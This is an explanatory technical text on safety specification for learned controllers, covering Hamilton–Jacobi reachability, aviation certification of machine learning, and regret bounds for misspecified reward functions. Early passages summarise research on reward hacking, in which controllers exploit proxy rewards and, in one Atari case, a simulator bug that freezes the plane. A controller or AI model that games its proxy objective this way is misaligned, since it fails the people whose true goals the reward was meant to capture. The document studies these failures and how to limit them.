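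The glucose proxy led to a loss of true reward without an abrupt shift. It scored only the patient's medical risk, whereas the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks made treatment more expensive overall, so they must have used more than that much extra insulin for each visit avoided. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose objective is the true one. Pan and colleagues adopt the view of a patient who struggles to pay for insulin, but an engineer concerned only with medical safety would choose the larger network.

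Other ways of strengthening the optimiser had similar effects. In the Atari game, longer training at first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Giving the traffic controller finer control over its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true one. In most cases, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation over 30 runs of a controller, even after training, so a designer who compared them on sample runs could have been reassured about the proxy.

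These experiments support only the claim that optimisers *tend* to find gaps. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose wrong proxies, yet four of the nine did no damage. In one Atari case, larger networks did better on both rewards, although some controllers found a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. That gap was in the model of the world, which a proof would also have taken as given.

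Later work suggests that designers can limit the damage from an imperfect reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) returned to the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations and penalised controllers for visiting states that a trusted controller rarely visits, which reduced the loss of true reward. They define *reward hacking* as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the trusted controller, but optimising the proxy produces a controller that earns less true reward than the trusted one. Their method requires a controller that already performs acceptably, and it lowers the average loss without ruling out any particular failure.

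### How much of the objective has to be precise

A simulated car stuck on a slip road harms no one. The designer notices it, rewrites the reward and trains again, much as the teams in the audit by Knox and colleagues did. This method is unsuitable when the first bad run kills someone. At Warsaw, the remaining runway was too short to stop the aircraft by the time the braking systems began to work. Few engineers would deny that such failures are irreversible, so they disagree mostly about what that implies.

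One objection is that only the safety constraint has to be precise, and the reward can stay rough. For the diabetic patient, the designer could require blood glucose to stay within the healthy range and minimise the cost of insulin within that limit. A wrong price for insulin would then make the treatment expensive, but not dangerous. This is a good objection, and it makes the task much smaller, because nobody has to rank all the acceptable treatments. But the constraint must still include every kind of failure that matters. The optimiser can worsen anything left out, like the political consequences in the epidemic proxy. The A320's rule covered deployment in the air precisely but left out the danger of late deployment on the ground.

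Engineers can also use a margin in place of accuracy, by deliberately making the failure set too large. If they know only that the car's camera overstates the distance to the wall by at most 2 metres, they can declare every reading below 2 metres a failure. A proof that the reading never falls below 2 metres then guarantees that the bumper never passes the wall, even though the camera's exact error is unknown. But a margin can also rule out states the car needs to reach. If the car's task is to halt at a reading of 2 metres or less, the only acceptable reading is now exactly 2 metres, and a slightly larger margin would make the task impossible.

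A margin also requires a safe action in the states it adds. The A320's rule was already cautious about deployment in flight, since it treated an aircraft with only one gear compressed as airborne. That caution does little harm in the air, but on a wet runway it took away two of the three means of braking. When hazards lie on both sides of a boundary, a larger margin against one leaves less room to avoid the other, so the designer has to know fairly accurately where the boundary is.

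Another objection is that specifications can be corrected after deployment, as most software is. Airbus could change the braking logic after Warsaw, and other A320 crews could benefit. But someone has to notice the error before it does serious harm, and abrupt shifts like those in the traffic simulations give little warning. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors for such shifts. Each detector compared a controller's actions with those of a controller that people had checked, then classified the first as acceptable or problematic. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%, the best result was 88.9%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Correcting a specification also means checking the controller again, and possibly changing it. Kresse and colleagues warn that retraining alters a controller everywhere and so may introduce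 new failures.

These objections narrow the conclusion. Accuracy matters most near irreversible failures, where the designer needs to know whether any remaining error makes the constraint too strict or too permissive. The constraint can be less precise where a safety margin reduces performance only slightly or a mistake is recoverable, and the reward as a whole does not need to be precise.

### Requirements that are easy and hard to state

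Researchers disagree about how hard it is to state safety requirements. Kresse and colleagues say that stating them is often straightforward and that enforcing them is the difficult part. Their examples are a vehicle that should not collide with another road user, a robot that should stay out of a forbidden region, and a physical process that should remain within set limits. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, take the opposite view for complex problems. They say it is difficult, for example, to write by hand a constraint that keeps an off-road vehicle away from any terrain that would make it flip over.

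Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of example. A collision is an event, and so is a rollover, which can be defined in one line as the vehicle lying on its side or roof. "Terrain that would make it flip over" is a prediction that depends on the vehicle's speed, the slope and the grip of the tyres. An engineer with a good model of these could write down the event and compute the prediction by reachability analysis. Off-road, she may have no such model, which is one reason to try to learn the constraint from examples of safe driving.

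The rest of the difficulty lies in the sensors. "Do not collide with another road user" is simple to specify in a simulator, where each road user has known coordinates. A real car has camera images and radar echoes, so someone has to define "road user" in terms of those. Similarly, the A320's designers had to define "on the ground" in terms of shock absorbers and wheel speeds. Both views can therefore be right about the same requirement, since it may be easy to write as a sentence but errors can enter when it is translated into measured quantities.

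### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Aviation regulators have traditionally handled this translation by breaking requirements down. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do, divide that into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and trace every part of the code back to a requirement. Learned components don't fit this scheme. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour of such a component emerges from training instead of from written statements of what it "shall" do. Engineers also can't trace a single number inside a neural network to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, a standard check on test suites, loses its value too, because a single input exercises the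 whole network to some degree.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that this breakdown of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour. It still expects developers to define requirements and to show that the system performs its intended function within a declared range of operating conditions. It suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, what decisions the system may influence and what it should not be used for.

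EASA also uses the term *learning assurance*. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, this is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets "the applicable requirements". Learning assurance therefore takes the requirements as given, as a proof does.

Regulators have so far limited what they will approve. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) report that EASA would at first accept only components trained offline on labelled examples, and none at the two highest levels of criticality. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. An early one was a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. The FAA's published principles would also require developers to show that a system's decisions can be traced to requirements.

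In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its latest guidance, which for the first time covers reinforcement learning and operations where the human user may be absent. Comments were due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The binding rules are further behind. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments or issued a second proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

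The matching industry standard is a joint project of two standards bodies, SAE International, which calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. It covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave a target publication date of June 2026, while a EUROCAE project page gave the end of 2026.

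The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for two sources of danger in cars. ISO 26262 covers electronic systems that malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including those caused by an incomplete specification. It would apply to a car with the equivalent of the A320's braking rule. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles and covers how to derive their safety requirements.

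### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same kind of proof to far more general AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The braking proof was also built from a model and a specification, but on a much smaller scale.

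Critics doubt that guarantees about the model will apply to the world at that scale. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, not about the physical world. The specification raises a similar difficulty. A defender can answer that the framework needs only a conservative description of unacceptable outcomes, the oversized failure set again, and not a complete account of human values. That answer is plausible for a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers already work with numerical limits on voltage, temperature and pressure. It is far less clear which measurable quantities would define harm for a general-purpose system that advises millions of people, or how large a margin the system could have and still be useful.

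## Reachability and the set of states from which failure can be avoided

Reachability analysis finds all the states in which failure has not happened yet but no controller can prevent it. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the wall, is in such a state. It has not failed, since failure means that d is below 0, but its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s each second, so it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. Even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall at 10 m/s.

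These states and the failure set together make up the *unsafe set*, the states from which no controller can guarantee avoiding failure under the worst allowed disturbance. All other states form the *safe set*. Control researchers often call the unsafe set the *backward reachable tube*. Qadri and colleagues point out that the unsafe set depends on the dynamics, whereas the failure set does not. A lorry that can brake at only 2.5 m/s² fails in the same states as the car, those with its bumper past the wall, but it needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

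### The margin function and the game against the disturbance

To determine whether a controller can avoid failure from a given state, Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes a number and checks its sign. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) traces this approach to game theory.

The analyst first chooses a *margin function* l, which is negative exactly in the failure set. For the car, l = d. If there are several requirements, l is the smallest of their margins. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated car that has to stay on a small race track, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s and not turn too fast. In that example, l is the smallest of the distance to the edge of the track, the two speed margins and the margin on the turn rate. This compares metres with metres per second, but the choice of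 units doesn't affect the safe set, which depends only on where l is negative. Multiplying the speed margins by 100, for example, would leave the safe set unchanged. The same change would matter in a reward function, where the weights of the terms affect which controller is best.

A run's score is its smallest margin at any time, like the robustness score in signal temporal logic. If the car ever passes the wall, the score is negative, and nothing the car does afterwards can raise it.

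This score depends on the disturbance as well as the controller. A guarantee has to cover every disturbance within the bounds, so analysts imagine an opponent who picks w at each moment to minimize the score, while the controller picks u to maximize it. This is a *differential game*, a contest in continuous time between players who influence the same system. Rufus Isaacs, whose book *Differential Games* appeared in the 1960s, used such games to work out when a pursuer can catch an evader.

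In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (2005), Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin let the opponent respond to the controller's present action but not see its future ones. They chose this rule because any advantage it gives the opponent can only make the unsafe set too large.

The *safety value function* V is the score when both sides play as well as they can:

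V(x) = min_β max_u min_{t ≥ 0} l(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time t of a run that starts at x, u is the controller's actions over the whole run, and β is the opponent's rule for responding to them. V(x) is therefore the smallest margin that occurs from x onward under the best control and the worst disturbance. The safe set consists of the states where V is at least 0.

### The braking problem solved

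With no disturbance, the car's best action is to brake fully. From speed v it stops after v/5 seconds and v²/(2·5) metres, and its margin is smallest when it comes to rest, so

V = d − v²/(2·5)

At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 metres. With 60 metres to go, V is 20, and the car can stop 20 metres short of the wall. With 40 metres to go, V is 0, and the bumper touches the wall just as the car stops. This counts as safe because d never falls below 0. With 30 metres to go, V is −10. The car would need another 10 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable even though l is still 30.

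Now suppose that a slope or a wet road can reduce the braking to as little as 4 m/s², so w can be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case, w = 1 throughout the braking, which gives V = d − v²/(2·4) and a stopping distance of 50 metres from 20 m/s. For a car at that speed with 45 metres to go, V falls from 5 metres to −5 metres. The car may well stop in time if the road is dry, but no controller can guarantee it.

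Mitchell and colleagues warn that this treatment can be too pessimistic, because it lets the opponent change w abruptly at any moment, while real quantities such as the weight of the car stay the same or change slowly. Here the worst disturbance is constant, so allowing abrupt changes does not make the result more pessimistic.

### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation

Few systems have a solution that fits on one line. The general method uses a relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that can follow it. If time advances in short steps and x⁺ is the state one step after x, then

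V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_w V(x⁺) }

The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest margin from the next step on. In the example without disturbance, full braking for a tenth of a second takes the car from 30 metres and 20 m/s to 28.025 metres and 19.5 m/s, where V is still −10. If the car coasts instead, it reaches 28 metres at 20 m/s, and V falls to −12.

Shrinking the time step to zero turns this relation into the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality*, which Fisac and colleagues write, in slightly different notation, as

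0 = min{ l(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x,u,w) }

V(x,T) = l(x)

V(x,t) is the best guaranteed margin between time t and a final time T. The gradient ∇V gives the slope of V along each state variable. The dot product ∇V · f multiplies each slope by that variable's rate of change and adds the results, which gives the rate at which V changes because the state is moving. The partial derivative ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes because less time remains.

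In every state, the smaller of the two terms in the braces is zero, so neither term is negative.

The term l(x) − V(x,t) cannot be negative because the run includes the present, so the smallest margin over the run, V(x,t), cannot exceed the present margin, l(x). The term is zero if the margin never falls below its present value, as when the car is standing still.

The other term is the rate at which V changes over time when both sides play optimally. If the worst moment is still to come, V is below l and this rate has to be zero. That is why V stayed at −10 while the car braked. For the car with a long horizon, ∂V/∂t is 0, the slopes of V are 1 for distance and −v/5 for speed, and the rate is

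∇V · f = 1 × (−v) + (−v/5) × u = −v(1 + u/5)

Full braking (u = −5) makes the rate of change of V zero. Gentler braking makes it negative, and coasting at 20 m/s lowers V by 20 metres each second.

The condition V(x,T) = l(x) applies when no time remains and only the present margin counts. The computation works backwards from there, and the unsafe set grows outwards from the failure set. At 20 m/s, a car can avoid hitting the wall within the next second if it is at least 17.5 metres away. For two seconds the distance is 30 metres, for three it is 37.5 and for four it is 40. For longer horizons the distance stays at 40 metres, because the car has stopped by then. V then no longer depends on t, and the guarantee holds for all time.

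In many problems V has creases where its gradient does not exist, for instance at states where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Mathematicians therefore use the *viscosity solution*, a generalised kind of solution that allows creases and is still unique.

### The safe controller

The solution also gives a controller, which in each state takes the action u that achieves the maximum in max_u min_w ∇V · f. This action raises V fastest, or lets it fall most slowly, under the worst disturbance. For the car, V decreases with speed, so the safe action is to brake fully. For the race-track car of Wang and colleagues, the same calculation sets acceleration and turning acceleration each to one of its limits in almost every state.

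Always following this controller would be useless, since it brakes as hard 500 metres from the wall as it does at 40. Fisac and colleagues show that the system can instead take any action where V is positive, provided that the safe action takes over as soon as V reaches 0, at the edge of the safe set.

### The 2005 formulation and its test on air traffic

Before 2005, researchers had several equations for the unsafe set, each with a defect. Of two earlier equations by Mitchell and colleagues, one could have solutions with sudden jumps, which are hard to compute accurately, and the other gave wrong answers for some problems with irregular shapes. The underlying difficulty is that, in the classical theory, a game's score depends on where it ends, so a controller could "avoid" a failure set by passing through it before time ran out. Mitchell and colleagues let the opponent freeze the motion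 at any moment, so that a system that enters the failure set can be held there until the end. They proved that the solution of the resulting equation describes the unsafe set exactly.

They tested the method on two aircraft that fly level at constant speed and can only turn. The state consists of one aircraft's position relative to the other, in two coordinates, and the difference between their headings. The exact answer for identical aircraft was already known from game theory, so they compared their result with about 240,000 points on the exact boundary and found an average error below 3% of the spacing between grid points.

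They then applied precomputed unsafe sets to about 1,600 cases recorded by the air traffic control centre in Oakland, California. Failure meant that two aircraft came within five nautical miles of each other. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Treating the other aircraft as an opponent could have produced far more false alarms, since real pilots do not try to collide.

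*Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) later extended the approach to reach-avoid tasks, such as stopping near the wall without hitting it. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) treats the reach-avoid task and four other standard tasks as special cases of a single task, which also makes it possible to handle some temporal logic requirements with deadlines.

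### Computing V on a grid

Software usually solves the equation on a grid, storing V at every combination of evenly spaced values of the state variables. It first sets V equal to l everywhere. It then estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring grid points, finds the best u and the worst w at each point, and updates V by one small step back in time, never letting it rise above l. It repeats these updates until V stops changing.

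The computed unsafe set is an approximation. Mitchell and colleagues designed their scheme to be as accurate as possible, but its errors can make the set too large or too small, so a state just outside it may be unsafe. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the exact solution, so a careful engineer adds a safety margin to allow for the grid's error.

A finer grid reduces the error but quickly becomes expensive. With M values for each of n state variables, the grid has Mⁿ points. This exponential growth is the *curse of dimensionality*, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) works out the figures for 101 values per variable:

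| State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 |
| 4 | more than 100 million |
| 6 | more than 1 trillion |

Storing one number at each point of the six-variable grid takes several terabytes. A robot arm with six joints usually needs at least twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, or about 10²⁴ points at this resolution. Refining the grid also requires smaller time steps, so computing time grows even faster than the number of points.

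Engineers use coarser grids for the variables that matter less. The race-track car has five state variables, and Wang and colleagues used 122 and 82 values for the two position variables, 72 for heading, 13 for speed and 17 for turn rate. Even with so few speeds and turn rates, the grid has about 159 million points.

Coarse grids can also cause controllers to fail. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports an HJ computation for a vehicle with six state variables that took over 115 hours on a reduced grid and produced a 2.4-gigabyte solution. If each value takes 8 bytes, the grid had about 26 points per variable. The resulting controller crashed before completing three laps in simulation, which the paper attributes to imprecise interpolation between grid points. The paper proposes a competing method, so there was little reason to tune the HJ controller, but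 a coarse grid would cause this kind of failure.

### The practical limit and ways around it

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems with up to three state variables interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. Wang and colleagues now put the limit for standard hardware at about six, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at five or six. Two decades of faster computers have added only one or two variables because, with 100 values per variable, each new variable multiplies the work by 100.

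Small problems can now be solved much faster. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve the two-aircraft problem in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card. A pursuit problem with four state variables takes 16 milliseconds, on a grid with 31 values per variable. According to them, earlier applications typically took minutes to hours per case, so engineers computed V once in advance and looked it up during operation. A robot that can recompute V many times a second can account for a new obstacle or a change in the wind.

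For larger systems, Bansal and colleagues describe several ways to avoid the full grid. Each works only for some systems or gives up some precision.

*Decomposition* splits a system into smaller subsystems, computes an unsafe set for each and combines the results. Suppose a system with ten state variables splits into two parts with four variables each and one part with two. At 101 values per variable, the three grids together have about 208 million points, compared with about 10²⁰ for the full grid. For some systems the combined answer is exact even if the parts share variables or controls. Researchers have used this method on six- and ten-variable models of quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors). It does not help if every variable strongly affects every other.

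Another option is to treat a state variable as a disturbance. If the slope of the road were a third variable in the braking problem, the analyst could drop it and let w cover every slope that might occur. The guarantee would still hold, but the unsafe set would be larger than necessary, because the disturbance can switch instantly from the steepest climb to the steepest descent.

*FaSTrack* uses a simple model to plan a route quickly and HJ reachability to calculate how far the real vehicle can stray from the plan. The planner then keeps at least that distance from obstacles. For linear systems, the *Hopf formula* allows V to be calculated at a single state by solving an optimisation problem, without a grid. Weekly and Bayen describe recent extensions to nonlinear systems that treat the error of a linear approximation as another disturbance, which again enlarges the unsafe set. Researchers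 also train neural networks to approximate V, which avoids the grid but makes the result harder to certify.

### Forward reachability and control barrier functions

*Forward reachability* starts from a set of initial states and a fixed controller, as in the verification approach that Kresse and colleagues describe. It shows only whether that controller keeps the system safe when it starts in those states. Backward reachability needs no controller in advance and finds every state from which some controller could keep the system safe. Forward methods usually describe sets with simple geometric shapes. For some of these shapes, as Wang and colleagues note, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, so the methods can handle larger systems. However, the computed set includes states the system cannot reach, and this excess can build up from one time step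 to the next.

*Control barrier functions* prove safety with an inequality. The designer looks for a smooth function h that is negative throughout the failure set and satisfies, wherever h is at least 0,

max_u ∇h · f(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This condition allows h to fall quickly while it is large but not to fall below 0, so a controller that respects it stays safe for ever. Many functions can satisfy the inequality for the same system, whereas V is unique. One of them for the car is d − v²/5, although it demands 80 metres at 20 m/s when 40 would do. Wang and colleagues explain that there is no universal recipe for finding h and that the resulting safe sets are often smaller than necessary. An engineer who does find one can use it cheaply, by choosing at each moment the action closest to the intended one that satisfies the inequality.

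Some standard methods for constructing h also ignore the limits of the brakes or motors. One of them, applied to the car, accepts every state in which v is at most γd, where the designer chooses γ. Wang and colleagues used γ = 2 on the race track. With that value, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 10 metres to go counts as safe, but keeping v at or below 2d from there would take braking of 40 m/s². The method also accepted many states outside the true safe set on the race track.

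### What the analysis takes as given

HJ reachability takes as given the dynamics f, the bounds on the disturbance and the margin function l. The version by Fisac and colleagues also assumes that the controller has access to the exact state at every moment, which no real sensor can provide.

Suppose the analyst allowed for braking as weak as 4 m/s², but ice reduces it to 3.5 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the wall, has a V of 0 and counts as safe, but it hits the wall at about 7 m/s. A driver or an onboard computer could at least notice this kind of error in the dynamics or the bounds, because the car slows down less than the model predicts.

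An error in l does not show up in this way. If l is the reading of the camera 1.5 metres behind the bumper, V is 1.5 metres too high in every state. A car at 20 m/s with a camera reading of 40 metres then counts as safe, brakes exactly as the model predicts and hits the wall at almost 4 m/s. Leaving a failure out of l has a larger effect. If a pedestrian stands between the car and the wall but l measures only the distance to the wall, V is the same as it would be without the pedestrian. The equation gives the best guaranteed value of whatever l measures, even if l measures a failure wrongly or omits it.

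## How accurate a reward function has to be

The camera behind the windscreen overstated the car's distance from the wall by 1.5 metres, so the safety value function V was exactly 1.5 metres too high, however long the car took to brake. Errors in a reward function can have a larger effect, because a return is a sum of rewards and each step can add a new error.

### Errors that add up

Let r be the reward function that describes what people want, and r̂ the one that the algorithm optimises. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, in any state and for any action. Write J(π) for the expected return of a controller π under r, and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under r̂. Each step contributes an error of at most ε, and discounting shrinks the later ones, so

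|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Now let π* be the best controller under r, and π̂ the best under r̂. Then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε/(1 − γ)
Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂)
Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ)

The middle line holds because no controller beats π̂ under r̂. Chaining the three lines gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

The left side is the *regret* of π̂, the best possible controller's true return minus that of π̂. Lobel and Parr (2024) use the same argument in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They also construct a system in which the return shifts by exactly ε/(1 − γ), which shows that the bound for a single controller cannot be improved.

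With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the regret can be as large as 10, so the bound cannot rule out a controller that incurs a one-off crash penalty of 10. Suppose the true reward is 0 at every step for a parked car, and −10 followed by 0 at every later step for a car that crashes immediately. If r̂ is 0.05 too low at every step for the parked car and 0.05 too high for the crashed one, then under r̂ parking has a return of −5 and crashing has a return of −10 + 5 = −5. With a penalty of 9.9, crashing would have the higher return under r̂, although no single reward is wrong by more than 0.05.

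To rule out an immediate crash with penalty C, the designer needs ε below C(1 − γ)/2, which is 5 for C = 1,000 and a discount factor γ of 0.99. Discounting reduces the penalty for a crash 500 steps ahead to 6.6 points, so ruling it out requires ε below 0.033. A higher discount factor gives the distant crash more weight but also lets errors add up over more steps. For this crash, a γ of about 0.998 allows the largest ε, about 0.37.

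Errors in the model of the dynamics can distort predicted returns even more than errors in the reward function. Lobel and Parr consider rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99, so returns lie between 0 and 100. If the model assigns 2.5% of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, the older form of the bound limits the error in a controller's predicted return to about 248, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100 anyway. Their tighter bound limits it to 71.

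These are worst cases, and in most systems the errors partly cancel. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the single-controller bound that also covers errors in a learned model of the dynamics. The bound held in all 525 simulated configurations. It was about 65 times the actual error in the median case, but in the most extreme cases the error came within 0.1% of the bound. They also proved that random reward errors that average to zero only make one common training method noisier, whereas systematic errors, such as a reward that is always slightly too high for crashed cars, distort it however many runs it averages over.

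### Average error and worst-case error

The bound requires r̂ to be within ε of r in every state. People who learn a reward function from data usually measure its mean error on a set of test examples, which can be much smaller than its worst-case error. Suppose r̂ is exact in all but one of 10,000 equally common states, and wrong by 100 in that one. The mean error is 0.01, but the worst-case error is 100, so with γ = 0.99 the bound on regret is 20,000.

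Suppose we divide the car's distances and speeds into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and r̂ is wrong only in the cell where the bumper touches the wall at 10 m/s, where it omits a penalty of 100. If the car also earns reward for arriving quickly, hitting the wall at 10 m/s may have the highest return under r̂, in which case optimisation leads the car to the one cell where r̂ is wrong.

Underestimating the reward could be harmless. If r̂ were 100 too low in a state that the best controller never visits, the same controller would still be the best. Mean absolute error weights overestimates and underestimates equally, even though optimisation favours controllers that reach overestimated states, and underestimates matter only in states that a good controller visits.

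The mean error also depends on who collected the test data. If careful drivers hit the wall at 10 m/s only once in a million steps, the same fault produces a mean error of 0.0001 on their data, because they rarely reached the state where the reward is wrong.

### What a low test error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a low mean error is enough to guarantee low regret. Their *data distribution* D gives the probability that each state-action pair appears in the training data. They express the mean error as a fraction of the range of the true reward, and the regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst controller. They call D *safe* for a tolerance ε and a regret limit L if every controller that is optimal for any reward function with a mean error of at most ε under D has a true regret below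 L.

Their positive result assumes that D gives every pair some probability. A small enough ε then makes D safe, and it suffices that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of r) × p × L

where p is the probability of the rarest pair. A slightly stricter condition, with 2 in place of √2, follows from the bound for summed rewards. If the mean error is ε, the error at a pair with probability q is at most ε/q, since otherwise that pair alone would push the mean above ε. The worst-case error is therefore at most ε/p, and the regret at most 2/(1 − γ) times that.

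The condition is demanding. With 10,000 equally likely pairs, a regret limit of 10%, γ = 0.99, and the range of J at its maximum of 100 times the range of r, the mean error has to be below about 7 millionths of the reward's range. If the rewards in the wall example run from −100 to 0, the omitted penalty gives a mean error of 100 millionths, about 14 times this threshold. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million, the threshold drops to 0.07 millionths. Fluri and colleagues show that their condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible, so a better proof could not relax it much.

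Their negative result fixes ε in advance. D is unsafe if some controller has a regret of at least L and the pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under D. This is because a reward function could match the true reward everywhere except at those pairs, where it gives the true reward's maximum value. Its mean error would be below ε, but the bad controller would earn the maximum reward at every step and so be optimal. For example, if the pairs along a full-throttle run into the wall make up 0.5% of the data, a reward function with a mean error below 1% can rate that run as perfect driving.

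In some systems no data distribution is safe. Suppose the car's throttle has 100 settings, and holding any one of them drives the car into the wall. The 100 controllers that each hold one setting share no state-action pairs, because each uses a different action. Whatever data the engineers collect, at least one of these controllers accounts for at most 1% of it, which is too little to rule that controller out at an error tolerance of 1%.

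*Regularisation*, which penalises a controller for departing from a trusted reference controller, helps somewhat. Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough ε guarantees that the regularised controller has less regret than the reference, provided that D covers every pair and the reference is not already optimal for the penalised true objective. For any fixed ε, unsafe distributions still exist, although the bad controller's pairs must be rarer in them than without regularisation.

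A common form of the penalty can be too small to deter rare actions whose reward is overestimated. If a controller always takes an action that the reference takes with probability p, the penalty is λ ln(1/p), where λ is a weight that the designer chooses. For p of one in a million, this is about 14λ. But if the data come from the reference and the mean error can be as large as 0.01, the reward for that action can be 10,000 too high. As p shrinks, the possible error grows in proportion to 1/p, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots that uses this penalty.

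All these negative results concern the worst case. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single harmful reward function fits the data well enough, even if no realistic training method would produce that function. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how many practical failures arise this way. The theorems still establish that a low test error does not prove low regret.

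### Distances between reward functions

Comparing two reward functions number by number can mislead even when the comparison covers every state. Doubling every reward or applying potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the ranking of controllers. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores harmless changes. It first puts both reward functions into a standard form that removes any shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen collection of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into a distance:

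D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16 K ‖r‖ D/(1 − γ)

where ‖r‖ measures the size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely under either optimal controller, at any time step, as under the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a car with 10,000 states and 10 actions that is a billion, so the bound is useful only if D is extremely small.

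K matters because EPIC is still an average. To demonstrate this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage for a simulated maze where an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where its reward is higher than at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using transitions from an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new controllers and scored them on the true reward.

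| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's transitions, Mirage's measured distance from the true reward was the same as the true reward's distance from itself, yet training on Mirage produced a very poor controller. The mixture revealed the fault because its transitions often went around the wall and then strayed from the direct route to the goal. Someone who did not already know where the fault was could have chosen such a mixture only by luck or by covering all plausible behavior.

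Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC's bound because it compares the regret with the size of the rewards. The rewards can be huge even when all controllers have nearly the same return, so a regret that is small by comparison could still be most of the difference in return between the best and worst controllers. STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances that also take the dynamics into account. Each puts the rewards into a standard form, scales them to the same size and measures the remaining difference. The standard form removes shaping, as well as differences in how a reward is spread over the possible next states when its average for each state and action is the same.

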